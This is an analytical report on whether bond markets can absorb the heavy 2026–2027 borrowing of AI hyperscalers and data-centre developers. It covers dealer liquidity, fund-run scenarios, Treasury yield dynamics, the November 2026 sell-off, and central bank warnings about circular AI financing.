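An investor selling an Amazon share on a stock exchange usually finds a buyer within a second. But Amazon has dozens of different bonds, and on a given day there may be no buyer for the one an investor wants to sell. Bond investors therefore usually sell to a dealer, which is a bank or broker that buys bonds with its own money and hopes to resell them within days.

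Suppose a dealer buys $100 million of a 30-year Meta bond and expects to resell it for 0.4% more, a profit of $400,000. The dealer can sell Treasuries to hedge against a general rise in interest rates, but it has no equally cheap hedge against a rise in Meta's spread. If the bond's duration is 13, a 10-basis-point rise in the spread costs the dealer $1.3 million, more than three times the expected profit.

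Banks limit how much their traders can lose. If a trading desk may lose at most $10 million on a bad day, and a bad day means a 10 basis point rise in the spread, it can hold about $770 million of the Meta bond. If markets become more volatile and a bad day means a 30 basis point rise, it can hold only about $260 million. The desk may then have to sell about $500 million of bonds when its customers want to sell too.

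Capital rules also limit how many bonds dealers hold. Since the 2008 financial crisis, regulators have required banks to fund more of their trading assets with shareholders' money, which makes a large stock of bonds expensive to hold even when markets are calm.

Traders have several ways to measure how easily a bond can be sold, and each can mislead.

| Measure | Meaning | Example | Why it can mislead |
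|---|---|---|---|
| Bid-ask spread | The gap between dealers' buying and selling prices | A dealer buys at $99.80 and sells at $100.20 | The quote may only apply to small trades |
| Price impact | How far a trade moves the price | A $50 million sale lowers the price by 0.5% | News may have moved the price anyway |
| Turnover | The share of a bond that changes hands in a period | $600 million of trades a month in a $3 billion bond | It can rise in a panic |
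| Dealer inventory | The bonds dealers own, minus those they have borrowed and sold | Dealers own $5 billion and have sold $7 billion short | A low figure can mean spare room or a reluctance to buy |

### Few bonds at the dealers and no official buyer

BNY's *Hyperscaler credit* (2026), written soon after the Treasury expanded its buybacks in August, discusses who would buy if investors started to sell. BNY was concerned that dealers were "net short" corporate bonds, meaning they had sold more than they owned. Dealers usually build up a stock of bonds when companies issue a lot of debt. BNY thinks they may have lacked room on their balance sheets or expected new bonds to push prices down.

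Dealers' short position is somewhat reassuring, because they eventually have to buy bonds to close it. BNY acknowledges this but points out that the data combine all corporate bonds. Dealers could be short bank bonds while already holding more Oracle debt than they want.

BNY also found more "fails", trades in which the seller doesn't deliver the bond on time. It sees them as a possible sign that dealers are struggling to pass bonds from sellers to buyers. But dealers who sell short have to borrow the bonds they deliver, which is difficult if insurers are holding on to most of them. Some fails may therefore come from a shortage of particular bonds rather than a rush to sell.

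The most likely buyers in a downturn already own a lot of this debt. Among BNY's clients, insurers had added $18 billion of investment-grade corporate bonds in 2026 and asset managers $12 billion, while foreign investors had cut their holdings by just over $1 billion. BNY warns that losses on existing bonds could make investors less willing to buy more. However, US money-market funds held more than $8 trillion, some of which could move into bonds if yields became attractive enough.

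In 2020 the Fed promised to buy corporate bonds. It bought only about $14 billion, but the announcement often gets credit for narrowing spreads. BNY thinks the bar for another rescue is "extremely high" under Kevin Warsh, who might see wider spreads as useful discipline for investors. That is BNY's judgement, and Warsh could change his mind if ordinary companies could no longer borrow.

### Why the bonds may be easier to sell than most

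BNY itself saw "no immediate cause for alarm", partly because bid-ask spreads were still narrow. AI bonds are also unusually large. Meta's $15 billion sale in November had five parts, averaging about $3 billion each, while a typical investment-grade bond is under $1 billion. More investors own a large bond, so a dealer has more potential buyers to call.

Buyers also regularly take $25 billion of new hyperscaler bonds in a day, which suggests that in a calm market they could absorb $20 billion of older bonds from existing holders. Selling that much could be harder in a downturn, because holders can't wait for a good day as banks do with a new deal, and many of the usual buyers may be trying to sell too.

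Investors have also been able to avoid AI debt without abandoning corporate bonds. In September, Reuters' *Corporate bond buyers get picky with flood of AI debt* (2026) reported that investors were cautious about AI bonds, while demand for the bonds of banks and industrial companies was strong. As long as that continues, losses on AI bonds needn't spread to the rest of the market.

High ratings offer less protection when investors suddenly need cash. In March 2020 the average investment-grade spread rose from about 1 percentage point to about 4 in a few weeks. Investors sold highly rated bonds because they could still sell those. Many dealers stopped buying bonds for themselves and only matched sellers with buyers.

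### How a sell-off could grow

A sell-off could start with doubts about what AI will earn. In his September speech *Artificial intelligence, growth and financial stability*, Hernández de Cos (2026) warned that disappointing returns could turn the investment boom into a bust. Hernández de Cos, who heads the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), thinks competition is pushing AI companies towards building too much. He compares the boom with canals in the 1830s, railways in the 1840s, electrification in the 1920s and the internet in the 1990s. All four were important technologies that attracted more money than their returns could justify.

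A hypothetical fund shows how those doubts could affect bond prices. It has $10 billion of assets, including $300 million of cash and $400 million of hyperscaler bonds. The hyperscaler bonds make up 4% of the fund, which matches BNY's estimate of their share of the investment-grade market. If those bonds had a duration of 10 and their spreads rose by one percentage point, the fund would lose about $40 million, or 0.4% of its assets, and few investors would withdraw their money over a loss of that size.

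The danger is much greater if spreads on all corporate bonds rise. The fund's average duration is 7, so a one-point rise lowers its value by about 7%, unless Treasury yields fall at the same time. If investors then redeem 8% of the remaining $9.3 billion, the fund owes them about $740 million. It has $300 million of cash, so it has to sell about $440 million of bonds within days.

The manager may sell the hyperscaler bonds first because they are the easiest to sell. The fund then avoids selling rarely traded bonds at very low prices, but its sales can push hyperscaler bond prices down further than the news about AI justifies. Dealers whose risk limits have tightened then offer lower prices. Other funds value their own holdings at those prices, so they report losses and face withdrawals too.

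Fund investors also have a reason to withdraw early. Those who leave first are usually paid at that day's price, while those who stay bear much of the cost of selling bonds later. Some funds charge departing investors for this cost, which weakens the incentive.

A downgrade could force funds to sell even if investors withdrew no money. If agencies cut Oracle's rating below investment grade, funds that track investment-grade indices would have to sell its bonds, and many insurers would have to hold more capital against them. Microsoft and Alphabet have much higher ratings.

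Life insurers and pension funds could help stop the selling because they don't face daily withdrawals, and some would welcome higher yields. The largest hyperscalers could also buy back their own bonds at a discount. Cutting their planned 2026 investment of $750 billion by a third would save them about $250 billion a year, although existing leases and orders would delay some of the savings.

The same cut could ruin smaller companies that depend on hyperscalers as customers. If AI returns disappoint, Alphabet could therefore still be able to repay its debt while a data-centre developer defaults. A fund that holds both companies' debt might sell Alphabet's bonds to make up for its losses on the developer.

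### Would Treasury yields fall or rise?

Treasury yields would probably fall at first. Investors who sell shares often buy government bonds for safety, and they would also expect hyperscalers to borrow less. AI bonds seem to have added only about 10 to 15 basis points to the ten-year yield in 2026, so a halt in new sales might lower it by a similar amount. A collapse in data-centre building could lower it more by weakening the economy and leading the Fed to cut short-term rates.

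Closing some hedges would also lower Treasury yields. A hedge fund that has bought an Amazon bond and sold a Treasury short against it would exit by selling the Amazon bond and buying back the Treasury.

But yields could rise if investors who had borrowed to buy Treasuries had to sell them. *High public debt and shifting financial markets* (2026), a chapter of the BIS's annual economic report, finds that hedge funds' exposure to US government debt has more than doubled relative to GDP since 2022. Much of this exposure comes from trades that exploit small price differences, such as the gap between a Treasury and a futures contract on it. These trades earn so little per dollar that funds borrow heavily to make them worthwhile.

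Hedge funds mostly borrow through the repo market, where they hand over Treasuries in exchange for short-term cash. The lender may apply a "haircut", lending less than the Treasuries are worth. With a 2% haircut, a fund can borrow $98 million against $100 million of Treasuries. The BIS finds that about 70% of dollar repos arranged directly between hedge funds and lenders have no haircut. Some of these lenders still have protection because they collect collateral against all of a fund's positions together.

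Suppose a hedge fund has bought $10 billion of Treasuries with no haircut and keeps $50 million in cash. If lenders then demand a 1% haircut, that cash is only enough to keep $5 billion of Treasuries. The fund has to sell the other $5 billion even if it still expects the trade to make money. If many funds do this at once, Treasury prices fall, other funds lose money and lenders may demand even larger haircuts.

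A hedge fund that lost money on AI shares might sell Treasuries to raise cash, and nervous lenders might demand more collateral from all hedge funds. The BIS finds that a few dealers provide most of the repo lending to these funds, so a change of terms at one or two banks could affect many funds.

Pension funds and insurers can add to the selling. Many use swaps or repo to match the long duration of their liabilities, and they have to provide more collateral when yields rise. If they sell government bonds to raise that collateral, yields rise further. This happened to British pension funds in 2022. The BIS estimates that forced sales lowered UK government bond prices by as much as 7% and accounted for about half of the fall in prices after the government announced tax cuts.

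In March 2020, the ten-year Treasury yield dropped to about 0.5% as the pandemic spread, then climbed by more than 60 basis points in nine days while investors sold Treasuries for cash. The Fed bought more than $1 trillion of Treasuries within weeks. In April 2025, the ten-year yield rose by about half a point in a week after new US tariffs. The BIS attributes part of that month's market stress to hedge funds unwinding trades between Treasuries and swaps.

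The BIS expects central banks to step in more often when government bond markets stop working properly, although it warns that repeated rescues encourage investors to borrow more. The prospect of this support makes Treasuries safer to hold in a panic than AI bonds. The Fed would probably act quickly to keep Treasuries trading, but it might let spreads on AI bonds rise a long way before stepping in.

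Such episodes are rare. The BIS estimates that the US Treasury market has a 3.8% chance of stress like that of the 2008 financial crisis within three months when public debt is high relative to GDP, compared with 0.3% when it is low. If each quarter's risk is independent, a 3.8% quarterly chance is about 14% a year. These estimates are uncertain because there have been very few crises on that scale.

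### What happened in November 2026

AI shares fell in several waves. On 5 November, two days after the midterm elections, the S&P 500 index of large US companies fell by 4.4% and the Nasdaq-100 by 6.4%, according to the Chinese news report *Goldman says AI debt supply pressure is building in credit markets* (Wallstreetcn, 2026). A week later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, left over a scandal. On 20 November, the S&P 500 fell another 3.7%, to more than 10% below its October peak, according to *Bruising sell-off in artificial intelligence stocks continued* (Troise and Veiga, 2026).

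Some commentators thought Treasuries had failed to provide safety. In late November, Hargreaves (2026) wrote in the MoneyWeek article *Five funds to buy as the AI trade crashes* that the sell-off "even hurts safe havens". In the Fortune newsletter *The stock market faces a worrying scenario*, Brady (2026) quotes Bruce Lee, who runs Keebeck Wealth Management: "There should be a flight to safety and I don't see ...". Brady also notes that the ten-year yield was still near 5%.

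But the daily changes show that investors did buy Treasuries on the worst days. The ten-year yield fell from 5.04% to 4.93% on 20 November, the last trading day before Brady's article. That fall of 11 basis points is about as large as the estimated effect of all the AI bonds sold in 2026. On 25 November, when the S&P 500 was down as much as 3.2% before recovering, the yield fell from 4.91% to 4.87%, according to *Wall street recovers most early losses as pullback in AI stocks eases* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by KTBB.

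Treasuries and technology shares fell together on 12 November. MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026) linked the fall in Treasuries to high inflation and a stronger labour market. Traders put the chance of two Fed rate increases by the end of January at almost 70%, up from 11% a week earlier. The two-year yield rose by 13 basis points and the ten-year by 11. Expectations about the Fed are a better explanation for this than hedge funds dumping long Treasuries, which would probably have raised the ten-year yield more than the two-year.

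Lee has a point about the month as a whole. The ten-year yield was only about 7 basis points lower on 25 November than at the end of October, even though the S&P 500 had lost 5.2%. In many past downturns, investors could expect the Fed to cut rates. This time, however, inflation was 3.8%, and Xinhua's *U.S. stocks close mixed as tech shares retreat from rebound* (2026) reported on 24 November that traders saw about a 97% chance of a quarter-point rate increase in December.

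Safe-haven buyers may also have bought mainly shorter Treasuries, which would explain why Brooks saw no fall in longer-term forward rates. One of his readers suggested that people who sell shares want somewhere to keep their money until they buy again. They would choose bills and short notes, and buying those would do little to lower the government's 30-year borrowing cost.

Corporate bonds held up much better than shares. EconoTimes' *CCC Bond Spreads Top 1,200 Basis Points as Credit Stress Splits* (2026) reports that investment-grade spreads rose by only 11 basis points while the S&P 500 fell by nearly 10%. Spreads were still lower than they had been for more than three-quarters of the time since the global financial crisis. The S&P 500's total fall passed 10% on 20 November, so the comparison may leave out some of the worst trading.

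This is good evidence that a fall in AI shares doesn't automatically cause a run on corporate bonds, but we can learn little from it about how bonds would trade during a run. A fund with a duration of 7 loses about 0.8% when spreads widen by 11 basis points. But the ten-year yield had fallen by more than 35 basis points since the end of September, which raised bond prices by about 2.5%. A typical investment-grade fund had therefore made money, so its investors had no losses to prompt them to withdraw.

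Weaker borrowers had a much worse month. EconoTimes reported that spreads on bonds rated CCC, near the bottom of the scale, passed 12 percentage points, and that some distressed AI borrowers had estimated default probabilities above 60%. Investors were distinguishing strong companies from weak ones, which is healthier than selling everything. Still, widespread defaults among smaller AI companies could hurt the funds and banks that also hold the hyperscalers' debt.

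The hyperscalers also had little need to borrow during the worst weeks. Wallstreetcn reports that the five companies sold $67 billion of bonds in the week before the election results, which brought their total for the year to $296 billion. Goldman Sachs thought some of this was early borrowing for 2027, by companies that knew investors might become less willing to lend. Alphabet's sales in Hong Kong and Singapore on 12 November were much smaller than the deals before the election.

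Buyers were already demanding larger concessions on AI bonds before shares fell. Goldman found that concessions on AI deals averaged about 18 basis points in early November, compared with less than 7 on other deals and an average of 8 on AI deals since the start of 2025. By 27 November EconoTimes put the AI concession at 18 to 20 basis points, so the sell-off had hardly changed it. Goldman had expected investment-grade spreads to widen slightly beyond their March high by early December, a modest move compared with 2020.

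### What the central banks are worried about

The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the UK financial system and oversees the Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), gave its view on 26 November, after the sharpest falls in AI shares. The Bank thinks the AI boom is helping the world economy but that the scale and breadth of its financing make the financial system more vulnerable, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

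The Bank expects hyperscalers to issue more than $305 billion of bonds in 2026, more than twice as much as in 2025 and about 8% of investment-grade issuance worldwide. The Fed reports a much higher share for advanced computing, 31%, because it counts more AI companies and compares them only with non-financial borrowers. The Bank's percentage is a better guide to how much the whole bond market has to absorb, and the Fed's is a better guide to how much a fund that avoids bank bonds might have to buy.

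The Bank of England's estimate of just over $4 trillion in potential hyperscaler exposure includes existing debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup facilities (EconoTimes, *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure*, 2026). It covers SpaceX as well as the five hyperscalers and is not a forecast of losses (Faisal, *Bank of England Warns AI's $4 Trillion Financing Web Could Spread Stress*, 2026). The largest AI firms' reported debt is only about a fifth as large, so most of the estimate isn't debt that investors could suddenly sell.

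The other commitments still matter because they link companies that may look unrelated in a bond portfolio. Suppose a chip maker buys shares in an AI company, which uses the money to order chips and rent a data centre. If the AI company fails, the chip maker loses both its investment and a customer, and the data centre's owner loses the rent. An investor who lent to all three is much less diversified than the list of names suggests. Faisal quotes the committee's description of AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque".

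The Bank also thinks trouble in one part of this network is increasingly likely to spread to others, according to the Hong Kong Economic Journal's *Bank of England says surge in AI borrowing adds to financial system risks* (2026). Even after the November falls, the Bank considered share prices high on some measures and heavily dependent on the profits investors expect from AI.

The Fed's November Financial Stability Report estimates that similar commitments total more than $3 trillion. It uses data up to 28 October, so it doesn't cover the sell-off.

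Both central banks are also concerned about debt that hardly trades at all. An investor can usually get a price for an Alphabet bond the same day, even if it is a low one. A credit fund that has lent privately to a data centre with a single tenant may find no buyer for the loan, and it may not report a loss until the tenant stops paying. If the fund's own investors want their money back before then, it may have to sell any Alphabet bonds it holds instead.

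## Is there enough money for the next phase of AI building?

Investors can probably supply what the four largest hyperscalers need for 2027, but at a higher price than in early 2026. When Waters asked in November whether markets had enough liquidity for the AI boom, the five hyperscalers had just reported a quarter in which they spent $33 billion more than their operations brought in. The outlook is less certain for Oracle, AI laboratories such as OpenAI, and developers who build data centres and rent them out, because they depend more on outside money. Higher borrowing costs would stop some of their projects long before investors ran out of cash.

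### What the companies plan to spend

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft spent more than $210 billion on capital expenditure (capex), which covers long-lived assets such as buildings and servers, in the third quarter of 2026. That was 84% more than a year earlier, according to Fitzgerald's *Follow the CAPEX* (2026). The companies expect to spend $720 billion to $740 billion in the full year, which leaves $205 billion to $225 billion for the fourth quarter.

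Their early guidance for 2027 has no numbers. Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its capex to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably reach $1 trillion unless AI development is deliberately slowed, and Morgan Stanley has also forecast more than $1 trillion. They wouldn't have to speed up much to get there, because they would spend $820 billion to $900 billion in 2027 if they only kept up their fourth-quarter pace.

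TrendForce expects the five hyperscalers and four Chinese companies to spend more than $1.5 trillion on capex in 2027, up 60% from $957 billion in 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*. If the four largest American companies also raised their capex by 60%, they would spend about $1.17 trillion.

These forecasts exceed the best-known long-range estimate. The OECD's *Global Debt Report 2026* projected that nine companies would spend $4.1 trillion on capex between 2026 and 2030. (Its nine include Apple and IBM instead of ByteDance and Baidu.) The four largest accounted for $3.5 trillion of that, an average of $700 billion a year. If those are the same four companies, they are already spending more than that in 2026.

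### Where the money would come from

Alphabet's third quarter shows how a hyperscaler pays for AI building. Its operations generated $42.3 billion and its capex was $51.4 billion, leaving a gap of $9.1 billion, according to Rijo's *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit* (2026). Alphabet bought back no shares and raised $41.1 billion, about four and a half times the gap, by selling $28.7 billion of notes and $12.4 billion of new shares.

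The $32 billion left over from the money Alphabet has already raised, before dividends and other uses, could cover its fourth-quarter shortfall. Its guidance implies capex of $63 billion to $73 billion that quarter. If its operations generate another $42 billion, it will be $21 billion to $31 billion short.

Part of the third-quarter gap was also due to timing. Alphabet's operating income rose by 30%, but tax payments, unpaid customer bills, larger inventories and similar items absorbed $17.4 billion of cash. Without them, Alphabet could have paid for all its capex and had $8 billion to spare. Some of that cash should come back, though these items usually tie up more cash as a business grows.

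Free cash flow is the cash a company's operations generate minus its capex. The four companies' combined free cash flow was still positive over the year to September, at $62 billion, down from $209 billion a year earlier. Yet the five hyperscalers have sold close to $300 billion of bonds in 2026. Borrowing ahead, as Alphabet did, partly explains why they borrowed so much despite the combined surplus. Another reason is that Microsoft's spare cash isn't available to Amazon, and Amazon (2026) reported a free cash outflow of $42.4 billion over the same 12 months. The yearly total also doesn't fully reflect the latest quarter, because Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all had negative free cash flow by then.

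This rough estimate for 2027 assumes that the four companies spend $1 trillion on capex. If they spent about $640 billion on capex in the year to September, their operations brought in about $700 billion in cash over the same period. Growth of around 15% would raise that to $800 billion. Some of that cash would go to shareholders. Microsoft paid out $10.2 billion in dividends and share repurchases in the third quarter, according to Xinhua's *Microsoft's quarterly revenue rises 19 pct, net income up 32 pct* (2026), which is about $41 billion a year. Alphabet and Meta also pay dividends, so $60 billion is a reasonable allowance for all four.

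**gap = capex + dividends and buybacks − operating cash flow**

With these numbers, the gap is 1,000 + 60 − 800, or $260 billion. The table shows one way to fill it, but the split between the outside sources is a guess.

| Uses in 2027 | $bn | Sources in 2027 | $bn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capex | 1,000 | Operating cash flow | 800 |
| Dividends and buybacks | 60 | Bonds | 150 |
| | | Private credit and leases | 60 |
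| | | Share sales | 40 |
| | | Bank loans | 10 |
| **Total** | **1,060** | **Total** | **1,060** |

The gap grows much faster than the spending. The next table changes only the capex figure.

| Capex | Gap | Change in gap |
|---|---|---|
| $900bn | $160bn | −38% |
| $1,000bn | $260bn | – |
| $1,100bn | $360bn | +38% |
| $1,170bn (TrendForce's growth rate) | $430bn | +65% |

Each dollar of capex beyond the first trillion adds a dollar to the gap, because the first trillion uses up the companies' operating cash flow. A disappointing year for their businesses that cut operating cash flow from $800 billion to $720 billion would widen the gap to $340 billion. Cancelling every dividend and buyback would save only $60 billion.

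New data centres should bring in cash, but only after the companies have paid to build them. A server that Amazon buys in March may not earn back its price for several years. The gap between spending and incoming cash is largest while spending is accelerating, and it can close quickly if spending stops growing. If capex held steady at $1 trillion and operating cash flow grew by 15% a year, the four companies could pay for everything themselves in 2029.

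### Which borrowers can pay their own way

Microsoft is in the strongest position. It was the only one of the four whose free cash flow was not negative in the third quarter, and it could keep another $10 billion a quarter by suspending payments to shareholders. The Irish Times' *Microsoft’s cloud growth, cash flow offer respite from AI spending fears* (2026) described the October results as evidence of a widening financial divide among the biggest AI spenders.

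Amazon has a larger gap but fast-growing cash flow. Its operations generated $168 billion over the year to September, 29% more than the year before. Suppose its capex rises by a quarter in 2027, from $220 billion to $275 billion. Amazon will then be about $58 billion short if cash flow grows by another 29%, or about $81 billion short if it grows by 15%. Andy Jassy, its chief executive, told investors "We can fund this plan", which is believable because Amazon borrowed $62 billion in one year through two dollar-denominated deals. But Jassy also expects its cloud business to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028, and the plan would need much more outside money if growth fell short of that.

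Meta (2026) reported that third-quarter revenue rose by 26% but costs rose by 68%, so operating income fell by 37%. Free cash flow was −$2.12 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Meta Reports Offline AI Gains* (2026). To reach its guidance for the year, Meta has to spend $49 billion to $59 billion in the fourth quarter, up from $35 billion in the third. If its operations bring in as much cash as they did in the third quarter, it will be roughly $16 billion to $26 billion short. Meta raised about $25 billion by selling dollar and euro bonds in November. Its falling profits also help explain why investors charged it so much more than Microsoft to borrow.

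Oracle is less able to absorb a setback because it already pays 7% or more to borrow and has had to sell new shares alongside its bonds. The AI laboratories have to keep persuading investors to buy their shares. If a laboratory sells $20 billion of new shares to pay for computing, the buyers get 4% of the company if it is valued at $500 billion after the sale, but 8% if it is valued at $250 billion. At the lower valuation, the existing owners may prefer to order fewer chips rather than give up that much of the company.

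Some of the hyperscalers' cash flow comes from these weaker borrowers. Amazon's latest results list OpenAI among the customers that signed new cloud agreements. If an AI lab raises $10 billion from investors and spends it on Amazon's cloud services, Amazon records the money as cash from operations. A hyperscaler that doesn't need to issue new bonds may therefore still depend on its customers' ability to raise money.

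Data-centre developers need outside money twice. According to the OECD, banks usually lend for construction, often alongside private credit funds. When the building is finished, the owner repays those loans by selling bonds backed by the data centre. A developer who borrowed when such bonds yielded 5% may finish the building when they yield 7%, and would have to refinance at the higher rate.

Bankers have had to work harder on deals that depend on weaker companies. The Information, a technology news site, reported that they were finding ways to make financing attractive when it was backed by Oracle, OpenAI or xAI instead of a tech giant. FXStreet's *The AI boom is starting to look like a credit bubble* (2026) reports that one Oracle-linked financing took more than six months to sell to investors, and that some lenders considered selling parts of such loans at a discount. This is second-hand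 commentary from May and weak evidence by itself, but it fits the much higher interest rates Oracle has paid since.

### How much bond investors would have to buy

The OECD calculated that if its nine companies paid for half of their $4.1 trillion in capex with bonds, they would issue the equivalent of about 15% of past global issuance by non-financial companies. The report's summary gives the 15% as a yearly average, while the main text gives it as the figure for 2030. The yearly average fits the other numbers better. Half of $4.1 trillion over five years is $410 billion a year, which is 15% if past issuance was about $2.7 trillion a year. In the OECD's more cautious case, the companies pay for 29% of their capex with bonds, as they did on average from 2020 to 2025. The yearly average is then 9%, which implies nearly the same figure for past issuance.

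In 2026, bonds have paid for more than 29% but less than half of the hyperscalers' investment. The five hyperscalers had sold $296 billion of bonds by early November, almost 40% of the $750 billion TwentyFour expected them to invest. Some of that money is for 2027, so the true share is a little lower. If TrendForce's nine companies paid for 40% of their $1.5 trillion investment with bonds, they would issue $600 billion in 2027, or 22% of the OECD's historical average. If they paid for half with bonds, that figure would be 28%.

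Gross issuance may understate the burden, because the hyperscalers have few old bonds to repay. The OECD found that investment-grade companies worldwide, including banks, together added $768 billion to their bond debt in 2025 after repayments. If nearly all of the hyperscalers' $410 billion were new debt, it would equal more than half of that total.

But $410 billion is only about 1% of the $36.4 trillion of corporate bonds outstanding. Investors could buy that much by changing their portfolios slightly, if they were willing to own so much debt from so few companies. In the OECD's data, 9,235 non-financial companies sold bonds in 2025, and the projections assume that nine of them will sell as much as a large share of the others combined.

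Other borrowers will need money at the same time. Companies have to refinance 24% of outstanding investment-grade debt between 2026 and 2028, and 65% of that debt pays 4% interest or less. A manufacturer that replaces a 3% bond with a 6% one has a strong reason to borrow less, which would leave more for the hyperscalers. But power companies will probably have to borrow more. The OECD cites a McKinsey estimate that energy suppliers and makers of electrical and cooling equipment will need to invest $1.3 trillion in data-centre capacity by 2030.

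Private credit can fill only part of the gap. Morgan Stanley estimated in 2025 that private credit funds would supply $800 billion to AI over four years, or $200 billion a year. The OECD counted $59 billion of private credit deals with AI companies in 2025, almost seven times as much as in 2024. In mid-2025 the funds managed $1.8 trillion and had not yet lent or invested about $500 billion (28%) of it. Even if they put all of that into AI, they would be $300 billion short of the $800 billion. They can relend money as borrowers repay it and raise more from their own investors, but their total assets had grown by only 1% since 2024.

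### Is there a fixed pool of money?

Andrew Sheng, a former central banker and financial regulator, expects a "reality check" as liquidity becomes scarce. In *AI has been known to hallucinate. So have financial markets*, he points to SpaceX's stock market debut in June, the largest in history, which raised $75 billion. The sale is equally consistent with ample liquidity, since investors found $75 billion for one company and AI borrowers then sold several hundred billion dollars of bonds.

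Banks create money when they lend, so the supply of money isn't fixed. When a bank lends $1 billion to a data-centre developer, it adds $1 billion to the developer's account without taking it from another customer's. The developer pays a builder, who pays an electrician, and the deposit moves from bank to bank. It disappears only when somebody uses it to repay a bank loan or to buy something from a bank, such as a bond or new shares.

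A bond sale to a pension fund leaves the total amount of money unchanged. Investors can move money from other assets into AI debt. Shifting 1% of the world's corporate bond holdings from other companies to the hyperscalers would supply $364 billion, more than the gap in the 2027 example.

Bank lending is still limited, because regulators require banks to fund part of every loan with shareholders' money. If the requirement is 10%, a bank with $5 billion of spare capital can make at most $50 billion of new loans, however many deposits those loans create. It can free up capital by selling old loans, but only if investors want to buy them.

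The new deposits also tend to end up with builders and suppliers who don't want to lend for 30 years, so Meta still has to offer a higher yield to find another buyer for a long-term bond.

Companies can partly avoid that problem by borrowing for shorter periods. According to the CFR discussion, Treasury Secretary Bessent suggested that AI companies sell fewer long-term bonds and more medium-term ones. A five-year note carries about 30% of the interest-rate risk of a 30-year bond of the same size, so the same investors could absorb more borrowing. But the companies would have to refinance sooner, possibly at higher rates. Bessent has an interest in this advice, because it would leave more buyers for long-term Treasuries.

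Physical limits are harder to get around. If every electrician already has a job, a company can borrow money to hire one away from a housing project to work on a data centre, but the number of electricians stays the same. Somebody has to build or consume less, or the country has to import more. Economists call the resources left over after consumption real saving, and a shortage of it raises real interest rates. Microsoft has already met such a limit. In October it cut its 2026 capex forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in building capacity for it.

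If the four companies raised their capex from $730 billion to $1 trillion, the increase would equal a little under 1% of GDP. That is a large draw on US saving for one year, but other companies could free up much of the money by investing slightly less. In the late 1990s, American companies as a group spent far more than their internal cash flow and relied increasingly on debt. Haver Analytics, an economic data firm, finds that today's boom still looks somewhat different in this respect, which agrees with what Brooks found about companies' finances as a whole.

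In 2027, a shortage of investors willing to hold more long-term debt from a few companies therefore looks more likely than an economy-wide shortage of saving. Investors' willingness can change much faster than the supply of electricians. In a Bank of America survey cited in the CFR discussion, almost 40% of fund managers named hyperscalers' capital spending as the most likely source of a panic in the debt market. Many of them presumably own the bonds anyway. One reason, according to The Information, is that a manager who avoids AI and trails competitors for a few years may lose their job. Managers under that pressure keep buying while everyone else does, and could stop at about the same time.

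### Which projects would stop first

Higher yields would end some projects that lenders were still willing to fund. Suppose a developer wants to build a $1 billion data centre with $800 million of debt and $200 million of its own money. It expects to earn $80 million a year in rent after running costs.

| Interest rate | Interest per year | Left for the developer | Return on its $200m |
|---|---|---|---|
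| 7% | $56m | $24m | 12% |
| 8% | $64m | $16m | 8% |
| 9% | $72m | $8m | 4% |
| 10% | $80m | Nothing | 0% |

At 8% the developer earns no more than its lenders, who get paid first. At 9% it would earn more by buying Treasuries. The developer cancels the project even though lenders are still offering $800 million, and an observer might wrongly conclude that the money had run out. The effect is the same whether the borrowing rate rises because of Treasury yields or credit spreads. Government borrowing can therefore slow AI building, and AI borrowing can also raise the government's costs.

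The same two-point increase would hardly affect Alphabet. On $30 billion of new debt, it would cost $600 million a year, or about 1.5% of Alphabet's operating income in the third quarter alone. Alphabet is more likely to slow its building because customers are buying less computing or because shareholders object to negative free cash flow.

Data centre projects without a signed tenant would probably stop first, since their lenders have no rent to rely on. Projects leased to loss-making AI companies would be next, because their lenders have to worry about the tenant's next share sale as well as its business. Oracle could probably still borrow, but at rates that made some of its plans unprofitable. Meta and Amazon would have to pay more to borrow and might delay some construction. Microsoft and Alphabet would be affected last, and could gain if weaker competitors gave up orders for chips and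 power.

LGT Wealth Management's *Market View* describes the early part of this process, in which investors have so far absorbed the companies' fundraising but now want more compensation for it. Oracle's and Meta's bonds fit this pattern in November, but Microsoft's low spreads that autumn suggest that not every company has to pay more yet.

The trouble can also affect the hyperscalers, because they rent many of their data centres from developers. If a developer can't refinance, its tenant may get the building late or pay a higher rent. A hyperscaler can respond by guaranteeing the developer's debt or by building the data centre itself. Either choice keeps the project going but moves more of the borrowing or the risk to the hyperscaler, which widens the gap in its own accounts.

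Higher borrowing costs would also take time to reduce the total. Alphabet alone has about $1.08 trillion of commitments that stretch past 2031, as Rijo reports in *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (2026). At the end of September these included $924 billion of future purchases and $152 billion of other obligations, including leases that had not begun. Alphabet can stop ordering more, but it will have to pay for much of what it has already promised to buy, whatever yields are in 2027. So if investors became reluctant to lend, the companies might still borrow heavily for a year or more after they stopped approving new data centres.
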